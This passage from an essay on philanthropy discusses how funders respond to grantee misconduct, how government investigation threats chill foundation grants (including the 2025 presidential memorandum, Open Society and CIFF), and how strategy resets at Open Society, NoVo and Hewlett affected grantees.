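| Require an outside inquiry | People dispute the facts, or the board is too close to the accused | Interviews take up time, but pay and services continue |
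| Attach governance conditions | Controls are weak | More paperwork, which a small grantee may need extra money to handle |
| Pause payments | The next payment may be at risk | Uncertainty at first, then layoffs and lost services if reserves run out |
| Fund a leadership change | The wrong was mostly one person's | Jobs and services continue under an interim leader |
| End with a tie-off grant | The funder no longer trusts the grantee, but closing suddenly would do harm | Time to find other money, jobs or services |
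| Terminate | The wrongdoing continues and the board will not stop it | Possible layoffs and closures within weeks |
| Reclaim money | Someone misspent it | The grantee may have to repay it out of wages or services |

Asking takes very little effort, yet some funders don't do it. In October 2026 the British regulator criticised the Schwarzschild Foundation, a grantmaking charity. Its trustees did not check how recipients had used three grants of £250,000 until the regulator became involved, according to Civil Society's *Regulator finds ‘serious failings’ in how charity managed founder’s legacy* (2026).

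An outside inquiry is of little use if friends of the accused can end it early, as the Humane Society's board did. The funder should find out who appoints the investigator, who will receive the report, and whether the accused can contact witnesses during the inquiry.

Grantees sometimes offer to pause funding themselves. In 2018, Save the Children volunteered to stop bidding for British government money when the regulator began examining how the charity had handled harassment allegations against two senior executives. Such an offer may show that the board takes the problem seriously, but a charity that expects a ban also has a reason to volunteer first.

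A funder does not have to work through the list in order. Paying for a new leader can do much less harm than a pause. If an interim director and a recruitment search cost Larkfield, the invented research group, $150,000, that would be a quarter of its main funder's annual grant. But this only works if the old leader gives up control, and a founder who stays on as an adviser and still chooses the board has kept most of it.

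Reclaiming a grant can hurt other victims. KQED reported that shortly before the Parks Alliance closed, it had $1.6 million in assets and owed $4.6 million. If one foundation had recovered its whole gift, there would have been less for everyone else. Montana's attorney general avoided this problem by making Mortenson himself repay the charity. A funder usually can't force such a repayment on its own, but it can ask the board to pursue the person who took the money.

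### How common diversion is, and what scandals cost

American charities must report any "significant" diversion of assets on their tax forms. A diversion is theft or another unauthorised use of the charity's money or property. It counts as significant if the year's total exceeds $250,000, 5 percent of the charity's gross receipts or 5 percent of its total assets, whichever is least (*Charitable diversions*). If Larkfield's $300,000 reserve were its only asset, it would have to report a theft of more than $15,000.

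The Washington Post searched filings from 2008 to 2012 and found more than 1,000 nonprofits that had reported such a diversion, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Lawmakers React to Incomplete Disclosure of Charitable Asset Diversions* (2013). That is a tiny share of American charities, but the true number must be higher, because charities can't report thefts they haven't discovered. *An Investigation of Nonprofit Reporting of Significant Diversions of Assets* (2021) also describes evidence that charities report inaccurately even when they know about a diversion.

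The tax form also has no question about harassment. *Examining the Efficacy of Accountability Systems in Preventing Nonprofit Misconduct* (Lamothe, Ter-Mkrtchyan and colleagues, 2022) used alerts from Charity Navigator, a charity rating service, to identify 215 nonprofits with confirmed or alleged misconduct. The most common kind was financial fraud by individuals against their own organisation, but many cases involved something else. The sample includes only misconduct that came to light, so it can't show how often misconduct occurs.

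Evidence about lost income comes largely from famous cases. The Wounded Warrior Project, an American veterans' charity, raised almost $373 million in fiscal 2015, but its donations fell over the next two years after a scandal in 2016 (Nonprofit Quarterly). Such examples probably exaggerate the typical loss, because a scandal that donors ignored would attract little study. Oxfam lost as many regular givers in about six months as it normally loses in a year, according to Civil Society's *Haiti scandal had a bigger impact on Oxfam's regular givers* (2018), but more than nine in ten stayed.

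ERNOP (2026) summarises a study of how volunteers respond to unethical conduct at nonprofits. The moral intensity of a scandal, roughly how serious the wrong was, affected their willingness to donate but had no significant effect on their volunteering. This may be because volunteers have friends at the charity or see its good work for themselves.

These findings all concern individuals or total donations, so we can't tell from them how foundations react. A small donor can do little except give or stop giving, whereas a foundation can ask to see an investigator's report and set conditions. A foundation's exit can also do much more damage. Oxfam lost about a tenth of its regular givers, while its funding from the British government fell by 99 percent in four years. This example covers only one charity and one government, but it suggests that a scandal is a greater risk to a grantee with a few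 large funders than to one with thousands of small donors.

### Does leaving punish the wrong people?

The argument against dropping the grantee is that this mostly harms people who did nothing wrong. A disgraced director may leave with savings and a pension, while junior staff lose their jobs and, if the grantee runs a school, children lose their school. They had no control over the director and often couldn't have known about the misconduct. Work that was worth funding before the scandal is usually still worth funding afterwards, and there may be nobody else ready to take it over.

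A funder who always stays gives the board no reason to act. Removing a successful leader is unpleasant and can be expensive if donors admire that person. The Central Asia Institute's directors put up with Mortenson's spending for years while donations rose. If a major funder had made its next grant depend on receipts and a yearly audit, the directors would have risked losing that grant by doing nothing. Staying can also harm innocent people, particularly employees who complained and must keep working for the person they accused.

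But a funder that always drops grantees after misconduct gives boards a reason to hide it. Suppose a board discovers a theft and expects to lose a $600,000 grant if it tells the funder. The board estimates a 30 percent chance that the theft will be exposed if it stays quiet, which would cost $1.5 million. Hiding the theft then has an expected cost of $450,000, less than the cost of reporting it. If the funder had promised to stay with grantees that report promptly and fix the problem, reporting might cost only $100,000 in accountants' and lawyers' fees. Some boards would report the theft anyway, but a funder should not make reporting cost more than hiding.

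The best policy is therefore usually to stay on condition that the board acts, and to leave if it refuses. Mordaunt was right to treat Oxfam's failure to report as worse than the misconduct itself, since no large charity can guarantee that all its staff will behave well. The threat to leave has to be believable, so the funder should set a deadline and keep to it.

This policy fails if the board can no longer do anything useful, for example because the accused person controls it or because the money is already gone, as at the Parks Alliance. A funder that wants to protect innocent people may then do better to help another organisation hire the staff and take over the work.

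### Allegations a month before renewal

Suppose Larkfield's main grant ends on December 31, 2028, and the foundation is about to renew it for two years at $600,000 a year. On December 1, two former employees separately tell the foundation that Larkfield's director harassed them. Their accounts are detailed and include dates, and one has an email showing that she complained to the board's chair in March. The chair did nothing. The director denies everything.

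If the foundation renews as planned, it commits $1.2 million and gives up most of its influence over the board. The two women will also reasonably conclude that the foundation didn't care. If it doesn't renew, Larkfield's reserve runs out at the end of June 2029, and its 12 other employees may lose their jobs because of misconduct that nobody has established.

The foundation should instead pay $200,000 to cover January through April and decide on the rest afterwards. It should first ask the two women what it may pass on, since even a date could identify them. Then it should approach a director other than the chair and set three conditions for the short grant:

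- The board hires an outside investigator who reports to directors with no part in the March complaint.
- The director goes on paid leave and does not contact witnesses.
- The foundation receives a written summary of the findings by April 15.

Four months of funding makes sense whether the foundation thinks the allegations are 30 percent or 80 percent likely to be true, because it costs a sixth of the full renewal and should produce much better evidence.

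The foundation should also promise in writing to pay the remaining $1 million if the board completes the inquiry and acts on the findings, whatever they are. Promising the money only if the investigator clears the director would give the board a reason to choose a friendly investigator and make the staff's jobs depend on the verdict. If the findings are inconclusive, the foundation should still renew, but ask for a way to complain without going through the chair. If the investigator confirms the harassment and the board keeps the director anyway, the foundation should leave at the end of April. Larkfield's reserve would then last until the end of October, four months longer than if the foundation had declined in December.

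Under this plan, the foundation helps pay the salary of someone who may have harassed two women, and some of Larkfield's best staff may leave instead of waiting for the result. Other funders may also renew in January without knowing about the inquiry. The foundation should press the board to tell Larkfield's other major funders that an inquiry is under way, but it should not circulate an unproven accusation against a named person.

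If the allegation were theft, the foundation should pay the $200,000 in monthly instalments and require a second director to approve every large payment, so that the accused director could not steal the money.

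## Government scrutiny and the chilling effect

A foundation controls the scope and length of its own inquiry into a grantee, but not those of a government inquiry into the foundation. The prospect of a government inquiry can be enough to change what the foundation funds. A chilling effect occurs when a foundation declines to make a lawful grant, or stays silent when it could lawfully speak, because it fears official punishment.

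A senator's threat to investigate has a chilling effect if it leads a foundation to stop funding a lawful national voter registration drive. A foundation that stops funding a drive in one city may simply be obeying the law, since federal tax law penalises private foundations for funding most local drives. A foundation that cuts its grants to pay a fine has suffered a penalty rather than a chilling effect.

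These cases are harder to tell apart when the law is unclear. A careful lawyer may advise against any grant that might be illegal, including many that a court would allow. The foundation will then believe it is obeying the law, even though most of the grants it gave up would have been legal.

### How pressure reaches a foundation

If the IRS revoked a foundation's tax exemption, the foundation would owe ordinary income tax on its investment returns, and its donors could no longer deduct their gifts. Appeals usually make revocation slow, but a living donor may stop giving as soon as an examination becomes public.

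Prosecutors can subpoena years of emails and grant files. Complying takes a lot of staff time and expensive legal work, even if nobody is ever charged. Grand juries work in secret, so a foundation may not know whether it is a target. Banks must also report suspicious transactions to the Treasury and are barred from telling the customer. A congressional committee can demand documents and question a foundation's president on television, though it can't convict anyone.

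Congress can also raise the excise tax that private foundations pay on their net investment income. A foundation that earns $600 million a year on a $10 billion endowment owes about $8.3 million at the current rate of 1.39 percent. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that would have charged the largest foundations 10 percent, or $60 million in this example. The Senate dropped the increase before the bill became law in July, but foundations had spent weeks not knowing how much money they would have left for grants.

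Threats of investigation can deter grants even if officials never carry them out. Suppose a $500,000 grant for protesters' legal aid would do $30,000 more good than the next-best grant, but the foundation estimates a 1 percent chance that it will provoke an investigation costing $5 million. The expected cost is $50,000, which exceeds the $30,000 benefit, so the foundation declines. If 200 foundations face the same choice, legal aid loses $100 million, although only about two investigations would have followed if they had all made the grant.

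Foundations may struggle to challenge such threats in court. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held that people who objected to Army surveillance could not sue merely because it had chilled their speech. They had to show a specific harm or the threat of one. A foundation has a better case if officials pressure its bank or its grantees. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue its claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties with the group because of its views.

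### From the Cold War to the war on terror

In 1952 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Eugene Cox, a Georgia Democrat, to find out whether foundations were supporting communism. The committee largely cleared them in its final report in January 1953. Carroll Reece, a Tennessee Republican on the committee, thought it had not looked hard enough and won a second inquiry. In December 1954 the majority on his new committee accused big foundations of spreading collectivist and internationalist ideas. Both Democrats dissented, and Congress passed no major law in response.

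The Tax Reform Act of 1969 had much more lasting effects. Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat, had spent much of the 1960s publicising how rich families used foundations to avoid taxes and keep control of companies. The Ford Foundation then gave Congress political reasons to act as well. In 1967 it funded voter registration among black residents of Cleveland, shortly before the city elected Carl Stokes as its first black mayor. It also backed an experiment in local control of New York's schools that led to bitter teachers' strikes. After Robert Kennedy's assassination in 1968, it gave eight of his former aides about $131,000 in grants.

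The Act banned most transactions between foundations and their major donors, to address abuses that Patman had documented. It also penalised foundations for funding lobbying and, largely in response to the Cleveland drive, most local voter drives. It set a minimum payout and introduced the excise tax, originally at 4 percent. The Senate Finance Committee wanted to limit foundations' tax exemption to 40 years, but the full Senate refused.

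After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the government gained new powers to freeze the assets of people who supported terrorists. In 2003, press reports accused Ford of funding Palestinian groups that had taken part in antisemitic agitation at a United Nations conference in Durban, and members of Congress demanded changes. Ford began requiring grantees to promise not to promote violence, terrorism, bigotry or the destruction of any state. The Rockefeller Foundation adopted similar terms.

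The American Civil Liberties Union refused about $1.15 million from the two foundations in October 2004 because it considered the terms vague enough to restrict lawful speech. The provosts of nine leading universities had raised similar objections. To protect itself, Ford had gone further than the law required by making grantees renounce "bigotry", a word that people apply to many lawful opinions. Grantees had to give up some of their freedom to speak if they wanted the money.

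### The presidential memorandum of September 2025

On September 25, 2025, two weeks after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed, President Trump issued *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 2025), which ordered a national strategy against political violence. Trump cited Kirk's death, two attempts on his own life and attacks on immigration officers, and argued that such violence "does not emerge organically" but comes from organised campaigns.

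Several of the orders concern money. Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which combine federal and local police, must investigate "institutional and individual funders" that aid and abet the violence. The Treasury must trace illicit funding and advise banks on what to report. The IRS must ensure that no tax-exempt group is "directly or indirectly" financing political violence, and refer any group that does so to the Justice Department.

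Even a foundation that funds only peaceful work may have reason to worry. The orders about funders concern crimes, officials must follow existing law, and the Georgia Center for Nonprofits' *The Organized Political Violence Memo* advises that the memorandum creates no new legal authority. But Trump also listed "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the threads connecting the violence, and people may lawfully hold all these views. The law firm Patterson Belknap points out that the memorandum describes political violence without precisely defining it. It is also unclear what counts as "indirect" financing. It might include general operating support for a tenants' group if one of the group's volunteers later throws a bottle at a police officer.

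On December 4, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors and police how to carry out the orders. According to the Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum*, she directed the FBI to examine possible domestic terrorism from the previous five years and identify those who "financially sponsor" the participants. She also ordered a list of groups that may have engaged in domestic terrorism, a bulletin on the funding of antifa-aligned groups, and cash rewards for information leading to the arrest of leaders of domestic terrorist organisations. A foundation therefore has to consider how investigators might regard grants it made years ago.

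In *Trump's Order to Investigate Liberal Groups Is Likely to Face Legal Challenges* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy), legal experts said the government would meet many obstacles. *Judges and Grand Juries Reject Trump's Efforts to Investigate* (Schulkin, Goodman and Khan, 2026) has since compiled cases in which courts and grand juries refused the administration's subpoenas, search warrants or indictments. These refusals should reassure foundations about their chances of winning in court, but less so about the cost of litigation.

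Some investigations have gone ahead. In June 2026, Fox News reported that a Manhattan grand jury had issued subpoenas over alleged financial crimes by Neville Roy Singham, an American technology entrepreneur who lives in China and funds socialist groups (Nomani, 2026, *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funding*). The same month, FBI agents searched the offices of the Ohio Organizing Collaborative, which registers voters. A Soros family foundation had given the group about $1.9 million in 2019 and 2020, according to *FBI Raids Soros-Connected Ohio Voter Mobilization Group in Fraud Investigation* (2026), published by the conservative outlet American Greatness. A board member called the search political intimidation. The Justice Department replied that a judge has to authorise a search warrant and that a target can't know what evidence it rests on.

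*Silenced, Sidelined and Under Threat*, published in September 2026 by Democrats on the Committee on House Administration, collects many such complaints. It accuses the administration of turning the IRS and national security powers against nonprofits as part of an effort to undermine the midterm elections. It also argues that threatened groups have to divert money from the people they serve, which is plausible because lawyers are expensive. But the report came out weeks before an election in which the Democrats hoped to win the House, and many hostile acts by officials do not by themselves prove a common plan to affect the vote.

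### Open Society stays

George Soros's Open Society Foundations have faced the most direct pressure. Three days before the memorandum, a senior Justice Department official, Aakash Singh, told prosecutors in at least seven states to prepare to investigate the foundations. According to *DOJ official directs prosecutors to prepare probes of George Soros' foundation* (Faulders, Mallin and Thomas, 2025), Singh suggested charges ranging from wire fraud and racketeering to arson and material support for terrorism. Trump called Soros, a financier, "a likely candidate" for prosecution, though Michigan Public (2025) reported that it was unclear what the charge would be.

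Open Society denied funding terrorism and said it would not change its American programmes. Its president, Binaifer Nowrojee, told Devex that it had received an inquiry from Congress but nothing from the Justice Department or the IRS (*OSF will maintain US programming, go to court if needed*). The Justice Department would not say whether it was investigating (Beaty, 2026, *'We will not be intimidated into silence'*). In May 2026, Open Society pledged $300 million over five years for democratic rights and economic security in the United States.

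The pledge is good evidence that the threats did not drive Open Society out of American politics, but they may still have had some effect. Open Society had committed only $20 million of the money for 2026, while keeping the pledge would require an average of $60 million a year, and it may have avoided particular groups. It had also spent years restructuring and laying off staff, so even a fall in its American grants would be hard to attribute to Trump.

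### The Children's Investment Fund Foundation leaves

The Children's Investment Fund Foundation (CIFF) responded very differently. The hedge fund manager Christopher Hohn founded this British charity to improve children's lives, mostly in poorer countries, and it had about $8 billion at the end of 2025. Its *Update for our partners* (2025), dated October 8, said CIFF was "no longer confident" that it understood American policy towards foreign funders. As a "precautionary measure", CIFF would redirect funding and move its contracts to organisations outside the United States until the authorities clarified the rules. Multilateral institutions with American headquarters were exempt.

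Devex's *Major foundation pauses grants to US, citing unclear policy changes* lists four of CIFF's American grantees in 2024:

| Grantee | CIFF grants in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Rockefeller Foundation | $12.7 million |
| PATH Foundation | $7.3 million |
| Piramal Foundation USA | $7.1 million |
| The Carter Center | $6 million |

These grants totaled $33.1 million, about 5 percent of CIFF's charitable spending that year. CIFF may have had other American grantees, so the amount at stake was at least this much.

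CIFF's halt looks like a chilling effect because CIFF did not mention any law that banned the grants or any penalty it had suffered. But it also did not say it feared punishment. The strongest alternative explanation is that its lawyers could not tell what the law required. A foreign funder has particular reason to worry, since its American grantees might have to register as foreign agents if they carried out political work at its direction. CIFF could also leave more easily than an American foundation, because it worked mainly abroad and could often hire a local organisation instead of an American one.

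Both sides in American politics have offered simpler explanations. The conservative watchdog Americans for Public Trust had accused CIFF of using foreign money to influence American policy, and Fox Business' *British billionaire cuts off funding to left-wing groups* presented the halt as a result of the group's report. The Social Change Nest's *Why The Children's Investment Fund Foundation (CIFF) Are No Longer Funding NGOs* attributes the halt to political pressure but describes this as "not confirmed". The Social Change Nest sells services for routing international grants, so it benefits if funders are worried. The timing is also uncertain. October 8 was a Wednesday, but Devex reported that CIFF released its statement on a Friday, so we can't assume that Trump's September memorandum prompted the decision.

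It is difficult to work out how much money American groups lost. CIFF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) repeats the reason for the halt and shows that grant payments fell from $631 million in 2024 to $574 million in 2025. But new commitments rose from $923 million to $1.45 billion, and CIFF expects yearly payments to fluctuate under its new two-year budget. CIFF now names only institutions that receive at least $20 million, because it makes fewer and larger grants. Unnamed grantees received 71 percent of the total in 2025. None of the four American grantees in the table would have reached $20 million in 2024.

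The harm to children may be much smaller than the loss to American organisations. If CIFF stops paying an American charity to run a clinic in Kenya and pays a Kenyan charity instead, patients may hardly notice. They would suffer if the new charity took a year to hire nurses or did the work less well.

### The case for scrutiny

Many of the people who want the government to investigate foundations are conservatives who dislike the causes the foundations support. Their argument still deserves an answer:

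1. Tax exemption is a public subsidy, so the public is entitled to know that foundations use it for lawful charitable purposes.
2. Rich donors can influence politics through nonprofits without facing voters.
3. Money can pass through several organisations before anyone spends it, so journalists and voters often can't trace it.
4. Officials with subpoenas can trace it, and should therefore investigate when they have reason to suspect a crime.

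The argument is convincing as a defence of investigations in general. Fox News reported that Singham had moved $285 million through a Goldman Sachs philanthropy fund and two shell companies, and ordinary donors could not have traced that money. Scrutiny can also improve the law, as it did with the 1969 ban on self-dealing. Neier and LaMarche (2026) both once held senior jobs at Open Society, and *Trump's Attack on Philanthropy* condemns the campaign against it. Yet even they place that campaign within a long-standing tension over wealthy donors' role in public life.

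The argument does much less to justify how officials have treated Open Society. Investigators should normally start with evidence of a crime and look for whoever committed it, but Singh started with a foundation and listed crimes it might have committed. The president also said he wanted Soros prosecuted. Officials could reply that they had evidence they were not ready to publish. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group, claimed that Open Society had given more than $80 million since 2016 to organisations "tied to terrorism or extremist violence", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump DOJ Prepares Investigation Into Soros Organizations And It's Quickly Leaked*. But "tied to" is a loose standard, and to hold Open Society responsible for a crime, prosecutors would have to show what it knew and intended when it made the grants.

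A good test of an investigation's fairness is whether officials would have opened it on the same evidence against a foundation that supported their own party. Outsiders rarely know enough to tell, especially while the evidence is secret, and foundations can't easily tell either. A foundation that expects unfair treatment may avoid lawful grants even if officials would have been fair.

### Counting grants that nobody made

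When a foundation cancels a grant, the grantee knows how much it lost, but a grant the foundation never makes for fear of government scrutiny may leave no trace. If a programme officer decides not to propose it, the board never votes, and the group that would have received it never learns that anyone was interested. Even if the foundation rejects an application, it can truthfully say that it had more good applicants than money.

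Lisa Pilar Cowan, then vice president of the Robert Sterling Clark Foundation, described the earliest stage of this process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *As Funders Face New Levels of Risk, What Does Bravery Look Like?* (2025). When she considered funding a new organisation, she worried about how people would see it and what would happen to her. She did not say she had dropped a grant for this reason, but if she had dropped one, a researcher could have learned about it only from her.

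| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | How many funders feel afraid or admit changing a grant | Funders who won't admit fear or don't recognise it |
| Grant records before and after a threat | Whether money moved away from threatened causes | Why it moved, and changes too recent to appear |
| Internal documents | Why one foundation declined one grant | Unwritten decisions and most other foundations |

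Surveys are the quickest way to gather evidence of the chilling effect. In the Center for Effective Philanthropy's May 2026 survey, about half of foundation chief executives named risk aversion as a barrier, but the survey did not measure how many grants or dollars were lost to fear of the government. Researchers could come closer to measuring that loss with an anonymous survey asking foundations whether they had declined any lawful grants in the past year for fear of federal action, and how much those grants were worth.

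Researchers can use grant records to estimate how much threats reduce giving by comparing threatened causes with others. Suppose foundations give $100 million a year each to immigrants' rights and to museums. After officials threaten funders of immigrants' rights, annual giving falls to $80 million for immigrants' rights and $95 million for museums. If giving to both would otherwise have followed the same trend, the threat caused $15 million of the $20 million drop for immigrants' rights.

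That assumption may well be wrong. David Wolcheck of Candid, which collects grant data, told Beaty that foundation support for democracy-related work tripled between 2016 and 2020 and then fell by a third in a single year. He said further research was needed to explain the drop. Had it happened in 2025, many people would have blamed Trump. Threats can also make some funders give more. The MacArthur Foundation pledged $100 million for voting rights, civil rights and democracy over 2025 and 2026. That increase could hide cuts by more timid foundations in the totals.

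Grant records can also make funding appear to fall when it has not. Lori Villarosa, who runs the Philanthropic Initiative for Racial Equity, drew on workshops and conversations with more than 100 organisers and foundation staff for *Racial Justice Programs Under Fire* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2024). One funder discussed continuing to support a black community group while no longer drawing attention to the people it served. A researcher who searched grant descriptions for words such as "Black" might count that money as lost, although only the funder's language had changed. Villarosa also heard of a funder that had closed its racial justice programme. Her examples are anonymous, and she was advocating for foundations to change course, so they are better evidence of the forms retreat can take than of how common it is.

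Internal documents are the best evidence of why a foundation dropped a grantee, but foundations have little reason to publish them, and legal advice is usually privileged. Lawsuits and former employees sometimes make these documents public. Even then, if a board acted out of fear, its minutes may record only a "change in priorities".

The evidence for 2025 and 2026 consists mainly of surveys, personal accounts and a few announcements such as CIFF's. It makes it very likely that some chilling has occurred, but it isn't enough to estimate how much money the chilling has cost. Beaty reports that comprehensive data on democracy grants will take several years to become public.

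### Does retreat invite more pressure?

Villarosa argues that foundations encourage further attacks when they give in. Officials and activists learn that threats work and make more of them. Each retreat also leaves fewer funders to share the scrutiny, which can push others to leave, as in a defunding cascade. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation took the opposite approach in its *Statement from RWJF on the Justice Department's Attack on Philanthropic Freedom* (2025), declaring that Open Society did "not stand alone".

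But Villarosa's main example is more ambiguous than she suggests. Edward Blum, an activist against affirmative action, sued law firms over diversity programmes open only to certain groups. After firms dropped those restrictions, he said there was "nothing left for us to do in that space". The firms that gave in seem to have got what they wanted, an end to the lawsuits, and Blum was then free to spend his time and money on somebody else.

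Standing firm can also go badly. McGeorge Bundy, the Ford Foundation's president, defended its grants combatively before Congress in 1969, and some people in philanthropy later blamed him for hardening opinion against foundations. Being cleared doesn't necessarily end the pressure either, since Reece began his inquiry soon after the Cox committee cleared the foundations. Some funders have tried to reduce hostility without changing their grants. The Council on Foundations started a campaign in June 2026 to show Americans how much they rely on charities, as Pollard (2026) reported in *Foundations are emphasizing their community services to counter narratives of fraud*.

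A foundation that visibly retreats from a cause probably protects itself while increasing the danger to others. Suppose leaving saves one foundation $50,000 in expected legal costs but encourages officials, which raises the expected costs of 199 other foundations by $500 each. The others lose $99,500 in total, almost twice what the first foundation saves, but it may still leave because it does not pay their costs.

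Foundations could change that calculation by sharing the cost of defending the first one that officials attack. Split among 200 foundations, the $5 million investigation in the earlier example would cost each of them $25,000. A foundation that knew the others would pay their share would have much less to fear from making a lawful grant, although money could not replace lost staff time or protect its leaders from prosecution.

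## Strategy resets and the grantees left behind

Foundations also drop large numbers of grantees when a strategy reset changes their goals or programmes, even if nobody is threatening or embarrassing the foundation. A rural clinic that has met every target can lose its grant because the foundation's new president would rather spend the money on climate change.

A planned end is different because the foundation sets a time limit in advance. The Hewlett Foundation, for example, ran a seven-year, $24.7 million initiative to reduce nuclear risk and closed it in 2015. The end still disappointed many of those involved. *The Legacy of a Philanthropic Exit* (Gienapp, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) explains that Hewlett kept extending the initiative, which left staff, grantees and other funders unsure when it would stop.

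In a spend-down, a foundation gives away everything it has and closes. The Gates Foundation plans to do this in 2045, after spending $200 billion over 20 years, according to Fortune (2026). All its grantees will lose their funding, but they have many years to prepare.

### Telling a reset from an excuse

A foundation that wants to get rid of a controversial grantee can call its decision a change of strategy. Outsiders can look for several signs:

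| Sign | Suggests a reset | Suggests a disguised response to controversy |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Planning began before any trouble, often under a new president | The decision came soon after bad press or an official's threat |
| Who loses money | A whole programme, including grantees nobody objects to | Only the controversial grantees, while similar ones stay |
| Tie-off grants | Everyone in the programme gets similar terms | The controversial grantees get little or nothing |
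| Where the money goes | A different field or method | Quieter groups doing much the same work |

Each of these signs can mislead. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan gave more than $400 million to support local election officials in 2020, and critics accused them of helping Democrats. The couple later said they would not fund the programme again, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *MacArthur, the San Francisco DA, and the Pitfalls of Funding Government Programs* (2024). The whole programme ended, but the backlash is the most likely reason. A foundation may also give a generous tie-off grant to keep its exit quiet, and a board can use a real reset to drop a grantee it was already worried about. The best evidence is usually how the foundation treats similar grantees, as Komen's grant to Penn State showed.

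### Why foundations change course

*Foundation Exits* (Behrens and Gordillo, 2019) surveyed 17 foundations, nearly all of which had stopped funding some line of work. The foundations' most common reasons for stopping were changes in their finances, leadership or priorities.

A new president has no attachment to the previous president's grantees and may have been hired by the board to change things. Julia Stasch became president of the MacArthur Foundation in 2014. The next year she dropped major programmes in housing, juvenile justice and conservation to concentrate on a few "big bets", according to Inside Philanthropy's *The Best and Worst Ways Foundations End Funding Relationships*. Living donors can change course even more easily, since few people can overrule them. Good Ventures, which pays for much of the work on AI safety, left several other fields in 2024.

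A foundation may change strategy because an evaluation shows that a programme isn't working, a fall in the stock market shrinks its budget, or its leaders adopt a new theory of what works. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that the Open Society Foundations came to see economic inequality as a cause of authoritarianism, after decades of defending democracy mainly through political and civil rights.

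These causes often occur together. For example, a new president may close a programme because of an evaluation that the previous president would have used to adjust it.

### Open Society resets twice

In January 2021 Open Society froze new initiatives and temporarily limited each programme to 25 percent of its 2020 grant budget, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Major “Transformation” Underway at OSF*. In March it told its American grantees by email that "the nature of many partnerships will shift". The New York Times' *George Soros Is Making Changes at His Foundation While He Still Can* (2021) reported that many learned only from phone calls over the following days that they would get a tie-off grant and, quite possibly, no funding after that.

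Open Society set aside $400 million for tie-off grants around the world, according to the Times. Inside Philanthropy's *Inside OSF's Radical Restructuring* reports $200 million, which may include only the grants that staff had recommended by then. Even the lower figure is about a quarter of Open Society's usual annual grantmaking. Most of the tie-offs lasted 12 to 18 months, and grantees could generally spend them as they liked.

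Mark Malloch-Brown, Open Society's new president, wanted to make fewer, larger grants. The foundation's median grant was $86,000, and half of its grants in 2019 lasted a year or less. The board decided to end or greatly reduce global work in areas including public health, education and cities, though regional offices could choose to continue it. Open Society kept its annual budget at about $1.2 billion. About 180 employees signed up for buyouts. Their union said staff had asked for more time to leave fields responsibly and managers had refused.

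The evidence mostly suggests that Open Society's reset was real. Its previous president traced the plan to a meeting about three years earlier, and the cuts included scholarships and public health, which were not its most controversial work. Political hostility still mattered. Open Society had powerful enemies, including Hungary's government, which had forced it to close its Budapest office in 2018, and Malloch-Brown cited the rise of authoritarian governments as a reason to change.

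The board approved another new model on June 28, 2023, six months after Soros's son Alexander became chair. In *Open Society’s New Operating Model*, Malloch-Brown told grantees to expect limited grantmaking from October until the end of February 2024 and staff cuts of at least 40 percent. He said the change was "not about belt-tightening". The 2021 plan had given more money and power to six regional offices. The new one replaced regional and thematic teams with teams built around "opportunities", so a surviving grantee that had spent two years getting to know its regional office might have to start again.

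That August, European grantees told the Associated Press that Open Society had not told them directly that it planned to cut funding in Europe (Fortune, 2023). In July 2024, Open Society announced that the restructuring was complete and pledged $400 million over eight years for green jobs (ABC News, *Soros' Open Society Foundations say their restructuring is complete and pledge $400M*). Its president later told Devex that the whole process had reduced its staff from around 2,000 to 500 (*OSF’s new strategy bets on longer-term, more flexible funding*).

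### NoVo leaves a field it dominated

Peter Buffett, a son of the investor Warren Buffett, runs the NoVo Foundation with his wife Jennifer. On May 11, 2020, early in the pandemic, NoVo emailed its partners about major changes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *NoVo Fund, Led by a Buffett Son, Criticized for Staff and Program Cuts* (2020) reported that NoVo was laying off half of its roughly 36 staff and closing its programme on violence against girls and women. It also planned to turn its programme for adolescent girls into a separate nonprofit. NoVo would keep its existing promises, but new grants would last only one year.

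NoVo blamed the stock market. It depended on yearly gifts of shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, and those shares had lost 25 percent of their value that year. That loss explains the one-year grants better than it explains the closed programme, because NoVo still planned to increase its giving in 2020, from $248 million to about $270 million. Peter Buffett also described a "philosophical shift" that had begun more than a year earlier, as he became more interested in local farms, food co-operatives and worker-owned businesses, especially around his home in Kingston, New York. His change of interest was probably the main reason the programme closed, and the market may have determined when he acted on it.

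Grantees had trouble working this out at the time. Inside Philanthropy's *“Heartbroken and Stunned.” NoVo’s Program Upheaval Sows Anger and Uncertainty* described an announcement that hinted at a shrinking budget but gave few details. It also described a blog post in which Buffett said twice that NoVo would have to review "every grant". He later admitted to the Chronicle that NoVo could have explained itself better.

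NoVo's exit was so serious because few other foundations funded this work on a similar scale. According to NCRP's *The foundation’s decision is the latest example of philanthropy abandoning Black women and girls*, NoVo had provided 96 percent of philanthropic funding for preventing gender-based violence. That figure must depend on a narrow definition of the field, and it excludes government grants, which many groups in the field rely on. But even if the true share was half as large, no other foundation could easily have replaced NoVo.

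### Hewlett gives up on a target

In 2006 the Hewlett Foundation launched the Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative, which paid for information that would help people choose effective charities. Its grantees included GuideStar, which publishes data on nonprofits, and the charity evaluators Charity Navigator and GiveWell. Hewlett wanted such information to influence 10 percent of individual giving in the United States, or $20 billion a year, by 2015.

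It fell far short of this goal. According to the Hewlett Foundation, a 2010 study found that only 3 percent of donors compared charities' performance before giving, and an outside evaluation in 2012 concluded that the foundation's grants had barely changed donors' habits. Hewlett decided to close the initiative in November 2013 and announced the decision the following March, after spending about $12 million.

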